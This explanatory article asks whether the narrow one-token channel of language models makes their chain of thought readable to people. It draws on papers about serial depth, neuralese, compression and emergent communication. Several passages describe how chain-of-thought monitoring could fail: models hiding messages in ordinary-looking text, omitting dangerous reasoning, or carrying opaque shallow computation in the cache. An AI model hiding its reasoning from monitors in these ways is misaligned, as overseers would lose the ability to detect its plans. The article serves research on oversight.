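# Does a narrow communication channel make neural networks reason in ways people can read?

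## What is the claim, and how narrow is the channel?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how text will continue. It is a neural network, so its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training rather than from rules written by a programmer. The most capable models now work on hard problems by writing text for themselves, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. That text often reads like a person's rough notes. AI developers use it for oversight, because if a model is planning something it shouldn't, the plan may appear in the text.

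Each step inside the network involves thousands of numbers, but between steps a standard model feeds back only one word or part of a word. This is a narrow channel. A channel is any route by which one part or step of a computation passes information to another, and a narrow one carries few bits per message. One hypothesis is that training commonly pushes networks to pass complicated internal states through narrow channels, and that the messages that get through tend to be ones people can read. The rival explanation is that models write readable notes because they learned to write from people, and that the narrowness has little to do with it.

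### From tokens to activations and back

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Its vocabulary is fixed and often contains around 100,000 tokens. The network uses a table to convert each incoming token into a list of several thousand numbers, which then passes through a series of layers. In a transformer, the design used by nearly all leading systems, each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from the positions of earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward step, which updates the list at each position separately. The lists of numbers that the network computes along the way are its activations.

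At the top of the stack, the network turns the last list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a sampling step draws one token. The network then discards that list and takes the chosen token as its next input at the bottom of the stack. *Use more text than one token to avoid neuralese*, a short forum post, describes this step as compressing the output to "one row of a lookup table".

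A forward pass does a vast amount of arithmetic in parallel but rather little in sequence. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, an essay from the research group Aether, counts the sequential steps for Qwen3-235B, a large open model with 94 layers. Each layer involves about five heavy operations that must happen one after another, so a pass has about 470.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, made the count stricter. They redraw the network as a circuit in which every operation takes at most two numbers as input, and measure the longest path through it. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the results. A toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output takes at most nine steps: two for the first hidden layer, four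 for the second and three for the output. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the same procedure gives upper bounds ranging from 4,490 steps for the one-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. These numbers are much larger than 470 mainly because the steps are smaller, so that a single matrix multiplication counts as many steps.

The quantity they are after is opaque serial depth, the longest run of sequential computation a model can do without passing through something people can interpret. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rule of thumb for a standard transformer:

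depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the length of the activation list, S is the number of tokens in view, and the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 100 layers, lists of 8,192 numbers and 131,072 tokens in view gets 100 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 8,600 steps. Doubling the amount of text adds only 100 steps, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-source chain-of-thought model above 17,000 steps, and only slow growth over recent years.

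Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve some problems that an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time. Planning a series of actions under uncertainty is one of them. A network with limited depth should therefore struggle to do much planning within a single pass.

A chain of thought lets a transformer do more serial computation than one pass through its layers allows. Each token the model writes allows another pass, starting from whatever the token records, so a thousand tokens of reasoning allow a thousand passes in series. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, concludes that in a transformer any sufficiently long chain of serial thought has to pass through the text at some point. The narrowness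 of each step doesn't put a hard limit on what the model can eventually work out. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), which uses an idealised model of a transformer with restricted internal bandwidth, notes that any problem a computer can decide can be broken into steps that each need only a constant amount of bandwidth, although this takes more tokens.

### Two kinds of training

Two stages of training affect this text differently. In pretraining, the network learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of mostly human writing. Using words the way people do makes those predictions better, so pretraining leaves the network with a natural-language prior, a tendency to use words with their human meanings.

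In reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, the model writes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to high reward. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common setup in which a final answer gets a reward of 1 if it is equivalent to the correct one and 0 otherwise. The reasoning before the answer gets no reward of its own. Korbak and colleagues observe that this kind of training shapes the chain of thought largely as it shapes activations, only through its contribution to a rewarded answer. So pretraining encourages the model to write like a person, but in outcome-based reinforcement learning the reward doesn't depend on whether people can follow the reasoning.

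### A chain of four claims

No single canonical paper sets out the hypothesis, and people who discuss it often run several ideas together. It comes apart into four claims:

1. **Pressure.** Training pushes networks of different designs, with different tasks and developers, toward passing information through narrow channels.
2. **Structure.** A message that has to fit a narrow channel comes out organised, with parts that recur and combine.
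3. **Legibility.** A human reader can state the content of such a message correctly without a special decoder.
4. **Faithfulness.** That content matches the computation that produced the message.

The hypothesis requires all four, and each can fail even when the ones before it hold. A compressed file is compact and highly structured, but people can't read it. If a student copies an answer and then writes out tidy working, the working is readable but doesn't show how the student got the answer.

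Korbak and colleagues' depth argument shows that some information the model uses must be in the text. They say outright that this does not guarantee anyone can understand it, since a model could in principle use tokens with meanings completely different from their usual ones. They add that a chain of thought might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) similarly distinguishes text that omits the information a reader needs from text that contains it in a form nobody can easily understand. It also lists a failure by the reader, in which the text states the relevant fact clearly but the monitor still gets the prediction wrong.

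The hypothesis borrows from several places.

- *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target* argues that specialised parts of a network must exchange messages in consistent formats, much as a customer ordering a complicated sculpture would specify the number of figures and each one's expression instead of assigning a number to every possible statue.
- That post leans on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different learners, people included, tend to settle on the same high-level concepts.
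- *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* defends a more qualified version, in which what a network learns depends partly on the world and partly on the network's own design.
- Linguists have contributed the idea that human languages are themselves efficient compressions, trading the size of a vocabulary against its precision.
- Korbak and colleagues supply the combination of forced writing and learned English: transformers must use the text as working memory on hard enough tasks, and "by default, humans can understand this chain of thought."

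The qualified version of convergence may not make a network's reasoning legible. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes image classifiers that label an apple correctly, as people do, but can be fooled by tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the picture. Their agreement with human vision is superficial, so agreement on ordinary cases is weak evidence of shared concepts. Similarly, the ordinary use of words in a chain of thought could be weak evidence that the model means what people mean by them.

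### Bits per token

A choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits, so one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits. A list of 8,192 activations, each stored in 16 bits, has a nominal capacity of 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits, about 7,900 times as much.

A longer text can carry more information. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025) states that a chain of L tokens from a vocabulary of size V can carry at most L × log₂ V bits about the answer. It gives lengths of roughly 200 to 700 tokens for template-style reasoning about code and roughly 2,000 to 7,000 for free-form reasoning. With a vocabulary of 100,000, even the longest of these chains has a lower limit than one activation list.

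| Message | Most it could carry, in bits |
|---|---|
| One token | 16.6 |
| Chain of thought, 700 tokens | about 11,600 |
| Chain of thought, 7,000 tokens | about 116,000 |
| One activation list (8,192 numbers at 16 bits) | 131,072 |

Arguments that models will abandon text often use this comparison, but it is easy to make too much of it. The figure of 131,072 bits is the space needed to store an activation list, which overstates how much thought is lost at each token. The numbers in the list are not independent of one another, their last digits are largely rounding noise, and later layers may respond to only some of the differences between lists.

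A more basic reason for caution is that the ratio of 7,900 to 1 doesn't measure the computation lost in sampling. With its weights fixed, a network computes its activations entirely from the text it is given. The top list therefore contains no information, in the strict sense, that isn't already in the tokens so far, and the next pass can read all of those tokens again. Sampling discards the work of computing that list, and this loss can matter a great deal. According to *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the model must then either "spend tokens narrating its intermediate state" or compute that state again from scratch.

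The discarded detail may also not have been worth keeping. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* acknowledges that tokens may divide the space of activations into the categories that matter. Discarding the rest might even help, because the early layers of the next pass would not have to sort through it. The essay replies, paraphrasing the researcher Eric Drexler, that it would be strange if the best language for machines that can use rich numerical vectors consisted of tokens standing for speech sounds. That is a fair point about what is optimal in the long run, but it doesn't establish how much today's models lose.

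### Is the channel full?

Sixteen bits per token is a maximum, and real text carries far less. Entropy measures how much it carries. For a single token, entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the probabilities p that the model gives to every token in the vocabulary. If all 100,000 tokens were equally likely, the entropy would be 16.6 bits. If only two tokens were possible and equally likely, it would be 1 bit, and if one token had a probability of 1, it would be 0.

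Wang, Yu and colleagues measured this on more than a million tokens of reasoning that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote while solving mathematics competition problems. Just over half the tokens (50.64%) had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% had an entropy above 0.672. If the paper uses natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning, 0.672 is about 0.97 bits, so four in five tokens had less than one bit of entropy, out of a possible maximum of more than sixteen. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports the same pattern in 45.9 million tokens from three other open models, where the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy added almost nothing to the total entropy.

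The few uncertain tokens are words like "wait", "however", "since" and "suppose", where the reasoning could go more than one way. The certain ones finish a word, a line of code or a formula. Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to change much about which positions are uncertain. After Wang, Yu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way, the top fifth of positions by entropy still overlapped by more than 86% with the top fifth before training. If anything, writing out reasoning appears to make text more predictable. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) reports substantially lower token entropy with chain-of-thought prompts than with standard ones.

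These numbers give little sign that models' reasoning is limited by the channel's bandwidth. One commenter under *Use more text than one token to avoid neuralese* argues that models have fairly easy ways to pack more into each token and that reinforcement learning ought to find them, yet the text stays loose and repetitive. Another imagines that text written under real bandwidth pressure would look something like *Finnegans Wake*, with several languages and words invented as needed.

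This is good evidence against a full channel in the crude sense. But entropy measures the sender's uncertainty, while the load on a channel depends on what the receiver could not have worked out with as little computation for itself. Suppose a model works out 17 × 23 in its activations and then writes "391". By the time it writes the number, it gives that answer a probability close to 1, so the entropy is close to zero. The bottom layers of the next pass have not done the multiplication, though, so the token can still give them the result of a whole pass.

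*Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) offers a measure closer to the receiver's side. It defines the usefulness of reasoning as the drop in uncertainty about the answer when the reasoning is available, H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Z), where X is the question, Z the reasoning and Y the answer. This drop can be large for highly predictable text and zero for rambling, unpredictable text, so it doesn't depend directly on the entropy of the text.

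Experiments that delete or ignore tokens have had mixed results. Wang, Yu and colleagues got the same performance from the 8-billion-parameter model when only the most uncertain 20% of tokens contributed to reinforcement learning as when all tokens did, and much worse performance when only the other 80% did. This suggests that the model makes its decisions in a small minority of tokens. But *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that pruning reasoning steps by their entropy worked no better than pruning at random, and that information about the task was spread along the whole chain. It also found no consensus in earlier work on what entropy captures in reasoning text, or on whether low-entropy tokens carry grammar or meaning. The two results are compatible if a few tokens determine the direction of the reasoning and the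 rest hold its contents, in which case low entropy is a poor sign that text carries no information.

So the raw capacity of a token is probably not what holds current models back. The sharper restriction is on where information can go.

### Text is not the only route across time

Contrary to the description so far, a transformer carries more than one token from step to step. It stores activations from every layer at every position in the KV cache, and attention at later positions reads from them. The model therefore has a very wide channel across time that contains no words.

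The cache cannot move information down to lower layers. Wang, Cai and colleagues state that when the network computes layer ℓ at position t, it can reach stored states from earlier positions only if they come from layers below ℓ. They call the stored work "depth-frozen". In a 94-layer model, something the network works out at layer 60 is available at every later position, but only to layers 61 to 94. Each time a later layer develops the result, the new version sits higher in the stack, until no layers are left. After that, a token is the only way to bring anything back to the bottom to go through the layers again.

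The chain of thought is therefore a bottleneck for depth, but not a narrow channel through which all the information needed for a task must pass. A commenter on *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* points out that unreadable thinking can already run along the entire length of a reasoning text, as long as it stays shallow. A model could detect many things in parallel, store them in its cache, and act on them many tokens later without writing any of them down. Korbak and colleagues accept that some dangerous actions may not require much reasoning, and for those actions the depth argument gives no assurance that the reasoning will appear in the text.

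Depth figures also assume that people can read the points counted as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user decide which points in a computation count, and suggest either testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that point alone, or asking what training optimised it for. Sheffield and colleagues use a permissive version of the second approach. They count tokens that descend from pretraining on human-understandable material, provided the model has not gained new kinds of output, even if ordinary reinforcement learning has garbled the text. They chose this deliberately so that a developer can calculate the figure before training starts, but it means that a low depth shows only that long reasoning must go through tokens, not that anyone can read them.

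All of this describes an ordinary transformer. Fortune (2026) covered a report that OpenAI's Astra model repeats some of its layers before producing each token, although OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This kind of looping adds computation at a single position. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* explains that it doesn't have to pass anything extra between positions.

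### Neuralese

Reasoning without words is called "neuralese", a term older than chains of thought. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) used it for the messages that pairs of neural networks learned to send each other in order to cooperate. In one of their games, two cars that cannot see each other have to cross an intersection without colliding. The messages were lists of real numbers, and training could shape them freely because they only had to be useful to the other network. The three researchers set out to build a dictionary for this artificial language.

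There were no bilingual speakers to learn from, so "Translating Neuralese" had to define a correct translation. Under its definition, a string of English translates a neuralese message if it leads a listener to the same beliefs about what the speaker is seeing. The paper also considers defining translation by matching behaviour, and shows with a small example why that falls short. One language has a word for each shape, and the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. A listener has to pull a lever marked large or small according to the size of the shape. For the hexagon in the example, translating "hexagon" as "few" leads the listener to pull the right lever but believe something false about the shape. A message can therefore be useful and in plain English without being true, so legibility and faithfulness need to be treated separately.

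The word "neuralese" once referred to messages between networks, but it now means reasoning that a single network passes from step to step as activations, without converting it into words. The full-bandwidth transformer is an example, since it feeds the top activation list back to the bottom alongside each token. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* defines neuralese as reasoning in long opaque chains of recurrence, and sets the threshold at 10,000 heavy serial operations without passing through a format people can understand. It takes the idea from the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger, who had set the threshold at 100,000. By the essay's count, reasoning models at the time performed up to about 500 of these operations in a pass.

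## Should a narrow channel make messages readable?

The case for readable messages starts from the idea that specialised parts of a network need consistent formats, since a part can't use a signal whose meaning keeps changing. A person who worked out such a format could read every message that used it. Experiments are needed to find out whether real networks use such formats internally. In theory, there is a decent argument that their messages would have parts that recur and combine, but a much weaker one that people would recognise the names of those parts.

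### What a code costs to learn

Suppose the customer ordering a sculpture must specify three attributes, such as the number of figures, their expression and their height, and each attribute has eight possible values. There are then 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sculptures. The customer and the sculptor could agree on a catalogue that numbers the sculptures in no particular order, and the customer could send a number. Or the customer could send one symbol for each attribute.

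Both codes cost the same to send. A choice among 512 numbers takes log₂ 512 = 9 bits, and three choices among eight values take 3 × 3 = 9 bits. But the sculptor has to learn 512 entries to use the catalogue and only 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 to use the attribute code. The gap widens quickly as sculptures get more complicated:

| Attributes, with eight values each | Bits per message, either code | Catalogue entries | Attribute-code entries |
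|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 512 | 24 |
| 4 | 12 | 4,096 | 32 |
| 6 | 18 | 262,144 | 48 |

The attribute code also works for sculptures that nobody has ordered before. A sculptor who knows which symbol goes with which attribute can learn all 24 entries from eight well-chosen orders, and can then make any of the other 504 sculptures. With the catalogue, the sculptor would learn only eight catalogue numbers from eight orders.

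So the structured code is easier to learn, but both codes have the same bit rate. A network would also be very unlikely to find the attribute code by luck. There are 512! ways to match 512 messages to 512 sculptures, a number with 1,167 digits, and only 3! × (8!)³ of them, about 390 trillion, give each attribute its own symbol. For training to find one of those, something has to make large tables hard to learn, such as limited data or limited memory. A large network that saw all 512 sculptures thousands of times might memorise the catalogue instead.

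### Limited memory and messages made of parts

The sculptures were convenient because their attributes varied independently. Much of the world is like that, and Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, use this fact to explain why human languages have words. They suppose that a listener is always predicting the next sound and can remember only so much while doing it. Their measure of the load is predictive information, the amount that the past of a stream of symbols reveals about its future:

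E = Σ (hₙ − h)

Here hₙ is the average uncertainty about the next symbol for a listener who remembers the previous n − 1 symbols, h is the uncertainty that remains with unlimited memory, and the sum is over all n ≥ 1. E is low if a few symbols of context are enough for the best possible prediction.

In their simplest simulation, a speaker reports the results of three weighted coin flips with a string of three letters, each 0 or 1. There are eight results and eight strings, so there are 8! = 40,320 possible codes. All of them carry 2.56 bits in three letters, so a limit on bit rate wouldn't favor any of them. Predictive information, however, is lowest only in the codes where each letter reports one coin. The letters of such a code are independent, so remembering the first doesn't help predict the second. In a scrambled code, the letters depend on one another and the listener has to keep track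 of them.

Futrell and Hahn then made two of the coins correlated. Once the correlation was strong enough, the best code gave the pair a single joint "word". The English word "cat" works in much the same way. Features such as being furry and being a mammal nearly always occur together, so "cat" covers them all and has no meaningful parts, while number varies independently and gets its own ending, "-s". Real languages fit the theory well. In all 61 languages whose vocabulary lists they tested, the real words had lower predictive information than versions with the sounds scrambled. Adjective-noun pairs from 12 languages also had lower predictive information than a large majority of the scrambled alternatives.

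This is good evidence that messages become organised under pressure. It also improves on the sculpture example, because it predicts that a message's parts should match whatever varies independently in the world. But the bottleneck in the paper's title is the listener's memory, and all 40,320 codes fit the channel equally well. A transformer can look back over everything in its context, so it presumably faces less of this pressure than a person does. It may still face some, since Futrell and Hahn cite evidence that neural networks struggle with languages that put related symbols far apart. They leave open how human languages came to have low predictive information.

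Low predictive information picks out the parts of a message but doesn't determine which symbols stand for them. Predictive information (E) depends only on the statistics of the symbols, so it would stay the same if the speaker swapped all the 0s and 1s.

### Do different learners find the same concepts?

A reader also needs concepts that match the parts. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, learners of the same world will tend to share concepts. Babies can learn a new word from a few examples, which suggests that they have already picked out most of the things a word might plausibly refer to. The classic objection, from the philosopher W. V. Quine, is that two models can make exactly the same predictions while having nothing in common internally.

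Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when translation is still possible. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but each explains them with a different hidden variable. Each variable satisfies mediation, which means that it accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy, which means that anyone could work it out from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent.

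Temperature is their standard example. If X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two distant chunks of gas in equilibrium, either state is enough to determine the temperature. Once you know the temperature, the molecules in one chunk give no further information about the molecules in the other.

If Alice's variable can be recovered from each observation separately, it is something the observations have in common. Bob's variable accounts for everything they have in common, so it must determine Alice's. Conversely, Bob could use a copy of X₁ or a copy of X₂ as his hidden variable. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it must be recoverable from each observation separately.

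The theorem suggests a way for a narrow channel to help, though it doesn't mention channels. If one part of a network observes X₁ and must send another part everything that X₁ reveals about X₂, a raw copy of X₁ would work but take many bits. Where a natural latent exists, any adequate message determines it, so no adequate message can use fewer bits on average than the natural latent. For the gas, a narrower channel would push the message away from lists of molecules and toward the temperature, which people have a concept for.

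This is probably the best theoretical link between narrowness and human concepts, but it has three weaknesses. First, natural latents don't always exist, and the interesting ones are usually approximate. Second, the guarantee applies in only one direction. If temperature is natural, an AI that predicts gases as well as people do must have variables that determine temperature. But to read the AI's messages, people need its concepts to be functions of human concepts, and the theorem guarantees that only for AI concepts that are also natural. Third, the theorem guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't provide it. If the network sent each temperature as an arbitrary code number, the message would still determine the temperature, but nobody could read it without the table of codes.

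Wentworth and Lorell also point to evidence that real networks converge. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the best-known version of this claim, networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even when one handles images and the other text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of this pattern came from how similarity was measured. Several standard similarity scores are above zero even for unrelated networks, and this false similarity grows as activation lists get longer relative to the number of test items. Researchers also tend to search every pair of layers for the best match, and deeper networks have more pairs, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

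To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the test items so that the two networks' representations no longer corresponded, measured how much similarity remained by chance, and counted only similarity above that level. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Agreement about which items are neighbours remained, but agreement about the distances between them did not. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) challenges the conclusion that the convergence is local, arguing that the comparison behind it changed two things at once, the size of the neighbourhood and whether relationships or numerical distances were compared.

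Either way, there seems to be some overlap in which things different networks represent as similar. This is mildly encouraging for the idea that networks share concepts. But two networks can both represent a cat as more like a dog than like a bridge and still use completely different symbols for all three. Some of the networks in these comparisons were vision models that write no messages, so it is hard to attribute the overlap to a narrow text channel.

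### People talk through a narrow channel too

Speech is a narrow channel that carries complicated thought in a form people understand. To measure how narrow it is, Christophe Coupé and three co-authors recorded ten native speakers of each of 17 languages reading 15 short texts aloud, according to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019). They multiplied syllables per second by the average number of bits per syllable. The languages ranged from five to eight bits per syllable, but speakers of the denser languages talked more slowly, and all the languages came out at roughly 39 bits per second. At that rate, a speaker would need 56 minutes to read out the 131,072 bits that one activation list can nominally hold.

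A narrow channel and readable messages can go together, but it is harder to argue that the narrow channel makes the messages readable. Spoken Spanish and Vietnamese convey information at about the same rate, yet a person who speaks only Spanish can't follow a conversation in Vietnamese. Speakers understand a language because they learned it from other speakers.

### Good compression looks like noise

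Pressure on the bit rate can also make messages harder to read. Suppose that a sender has four possible messages, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Two binary digits per message would be enough. A Huffman code, a standard compression method from 1952, does better by giving likelier messages shorter codes. It joins the two least likely messages into a pair, treats the pair as a single message, and repeats this until everything belongs to one tree. Each message's code is then the path to it through the branches:

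| Message | Probability | Code |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 111 |

The average length is (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3) = 1.75 bits. This equals the entropy of the source, so no code that preserves the messages can have a shorter average length.

With this table, the sequence A, B, A, C, A, A, D, B becomes 01001100011110. It contains seven zeros and seven ones, and the code produces equal numbers of each on average. The first digit of a message is 0 only if the message is A, which has a probability of one half. If the first digit is 1, the second is 0 only if the message is B, which has half of the remaining probability. After 11, C and D are equally likely. So if the messages are independent of one another, each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever came before it, and no statistical test on the digits alone could distinguish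 them from fair coin flips.

An outsider can't get far by guessing the codebook, because eight different codebooks have the same code lengths. One of them swaps the digits throughout, so that A is 1, B is 01, C is 001 and D is 000. Decoding the same fourteen digits with that codebook gives a plausible but wrong report: B, C, A, D, A, A, A, A, with one digit left over.

Codebreakers can exploit patterns in ordinary writing, because some letters and words are more common than others and some tend to follow others. Compression removes these patterns. Futrell and Hahn give Huffman codes as an example of optimal codes that should lack the systematic structure of language. If training removed all redundancy from a chain of thought, outsiders would probably find it harder to read. The loose, predictable reasoning that current models write is far from that limit, which may be part of why people can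 follow it.

A code can look random and still have structure, though. If customers order all 512 sculptures equally often, each message in the attribute code also looks like nine fair coin flips. The code's parts show up only when someone compares the digits with the finished sculptures. An outsider who can see what the messages refer to may therefore still be able to decode them, and has only 24 entries to work out instead of 512.

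### The relabelling argument

Even if a message has exactly the parts a person would choose, each part still needs a name. Suppose training rewards a sender and a receiver together. Let S(m) be the symbol the sender uses for meaning m, and let R(s) be the receiver's response to symbol s. The reward depends only on whether R(S(m)) is a good response to m.

Now take any permutation π of the symbols, such as the one that exchanges "left" and "right". Let a new sender apply π to whatever the old sender would have sent, and let a new receiver undo π before responding as the old receiver would have:

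R′(S′(m)) = R(π⁻¹(π(S(m)))) = R(S(m))

If the sender and receiver permute their symbols in the same way, every meaning still gets the same response, so the reward doesn't change. N symbols have N! permutations, which is 24 for four symbols and a number with more than 456,000 digits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The reward therefore can't select the code that uses words as people do.

Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, describe this symmetry in signalling games, where networks invent a code from scratch. They add that a training run is equally likely to produce any of the equivalent codes. In one of their games, networks scored 0.95 with the partner they had trained with and 0.24 with a partner from a separate run.

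This argument barely depends on the channel's width. A narrower channel has fewer symbols and so fewer permutations, but even a channel with two symbols has two equally good codes. The argument shows that if networks develop readable codes, something other than the shared reward must explain it, but it doesn't prove that their codes will be unreadable.

One possible reason messages stay readable is that the networks start with human language. Suppose the sender and receiver both begin by using "left" and "right" as people do. If only the sender swaps them, the receiver goes the wrong way every time, and the reward falls until the receiver swaps them too. Small changes to the human code therefore tend to lower the reward, even though a complete swap on both sides would leave it unchanged. Networks that start from random weights have no human meanings to preserve. Even in networks that start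 with human language, only the distinctions that affect the reward are protected, so a word that makes no difference to the answer could slowly change its meaning without lowering the reward.

Training penalties can also break the tie, but only between symbols that they treat differently. A length penalty, which lowers the reward for longer text, encourages short codes for common meanings, which human languages also have. But swapping two one-token words doesn't change the length. Bullard and colleagues raised the score with unfamiliar partners to 0.93 using a training method that looks for interchangeable symbols. The method worked only when messages were penalized by different amounts and some meanings were more frequent than others. A KL penalty, which penalizes a model for moving away from the word probabilities of a reference model, is far more specific. A reference model trained on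 human text assigns a probability to every word in every context, and almost any relabelling would produce text it rates as unlikely.

Relabelling leaves communication intact only if everyone who receives the messages changes at the same time. A human reader, a second model with fixed weights, or a compiler that has to run a model's code will keep the old meanings. Including such listeners is more useful for keeping meanings stable than simply preparing networks for unfamiliar partners. In *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, Cope and Schoots (2021) raised accuracy between strangers from 0.39 to 0.96 in a game with three options by reshuffling the symbols for every training game. The receivers learned to pick up a new code at the start of each game, so no symbol had a lasting meaning for an outsider to learn.

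### The natural-language prior

Pretraining gives language models an unusually good starting point, a prior toward natural language. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give this prior as their main reason for expecting a chain of thought to be interpretable. A model that used "left" to mean something else would have predicted human text badly, so the word should keep its usual meaning when the model writes a chain of thought.

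Brown-Cohen and colleagues attach two conditions. Training must have directly optimised the text to imitate human writing or to look good to human readers, and other training incentives must be fairly weak by comparison. Reinforcement learning makes the second condition harder to meet, because it rewards text for being useful in solving problems. In March 2026, they expected reinforcement learning to have a substantially weaker influence than pretraining in the models of the time, but warned that much more of it could make reasoning less interpretable.

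Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the conditions to six kinds of intermediate result, in roughly decreasing order of interpretability. The ranking has little to do with bandwidth. The chain of thought of an ordinary instruction-following model comes first. The intermediate drafts of text diffusion models come second, although these models revise a whole passage at once and so pass on far more than one token per step. The chains of thought of reasoning models come third. An experimental method that passes on the probabilities of many possible tokens, instead of choosing one, comes fourth. The researchers still count it as interpretable, since the representation is built from tokens and the training is unchanged. Vectors that replace the written reasoning come fifth, and whether they count as interpretable depends on how developers train them. Ordinary activations come last, because nothing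 in training pushes them toward human language.

If this reasoning is right, readability depends less on how narrow a channel is than on whether its contents come from imitating people, so a wide channel can be readable and a narrow one unreadable.

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, rely on the same argument. Sheffield and colleagues, who wrote its fuller version, explain why it matters how training reaches the tokens. Standard reinforcement learning can strengthen only texts the model has sampled, so training mostly explores texts that a pretrained model might write anyway. Suppose a new private code required ten word swaps, and the model would make each swap by chance once in a thousand times. It would produce the complete message once in 10³⁰ attempts. A code could still develop one word at a time, but each change would have to survive training on its own.

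Developers could instead treat the tokens as adjustable numbers during training and send corrections back through them from later steps. Sheffield and colleagues don't count the tokens of a model trained this way as rooted in natural language. The corrections would tune each message to be more useful to the next layer, and the changes needn't correspond to anything a person would recognise.

They also exclude text that training has strongly optimised to encode a model's activations, even when it consists entirely of ordinary English tokens. This is in tension with the hypothesis, which predicts that pressure to squeeze internal states into words will make messages readable. The exclusion is a choice of definition, not an experimental result, but it shows that people who rely on the natural-language prior expect it to erode under heavy pressure to carry information.

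For cases that theory can't settle, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase that means the same thing to a person, then checking whether the model still does as well. If it does worse, it may have been using something in the text that people can't see. Unfamiliar wording alone can also hurt performance, so Fabien Roger, who ran a test of this kind, first gave the models a little extra training on both the original and the paraphrased reasoning.

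Even where the prior holds, it covers only the content of messages, not the algorithm that produced them. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a text diffusion model first drafts "The answer is 8" and then "The answer is 7". Readers can see that the model's best guess has changed, but not why. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think a chain of thought usually explains more, because a language model imitates how people write out their reasoning as well as the words they use. This imitation of reasoning is a separate assumption, and it could fail even if every word kept its normal meaning.

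Brown-Cohen and colleagues also say the prior doesn't guarantee readable messages. Transformers can in principle hide messages in ordinary-looking text so well that no monitor could detect them, and the researchers expect that deliberately training models to do this would eventually work. Human writing also contains information that people don't yet understand. For example, a model could infer undiscovered physical laws from recorded experimental results. The researchers expect this to matter little in practice.

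Networks that have never seen human text offer a way to test whether messages are readable because the channel is narrow or because of the natural-language prior. If a narrow channel is enough, the codes these networks invent should be readable. If readability comes from the prior, their codes might have recurring parts, but an outsider would need a dictionary to understand them.

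## What codes do neural networks invent from scratch?

Neural networks that have never seen human text invent codes if they have to communicate to earn a reward. Most of the basic experiments date from 2017 to 2020 and used networks that are tiny by today's standards. The experiments' age matters less than usual, because modern language models have already learned from human text and so can't be used to test what networks invent from scratch.

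### How a signalling game works

The philosopher David Lewis described the signalling game in 1969. The neural version has two networks, a speaker and a listener:

1. The speaker receives an object, such as a photograph or a list of attributes.
2. It sends a message made of symbols from a fixed alphabet.
3. The listener receives the message but doesn't see which object the speaker was given. It either picks the object out of a line-up or tries to reconstruct it.
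4. If the listener is right, both networks get the same reward, and training makes the choices that led to it more likely.

Both networks start with random weights, so at first the messages are random and the symbols mean nothing. Nobody scores the messages themselves. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) treats picking an object from a set of candidates and reconstructing it as two ends of a scale, since picking from every possible object amounts to reconstruction.

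In games with photographs, researchers often give the networks a vision system trained on images that people labelled, so the networks may pick up some human categories from it. Games with abstract attributes avoid this problem.

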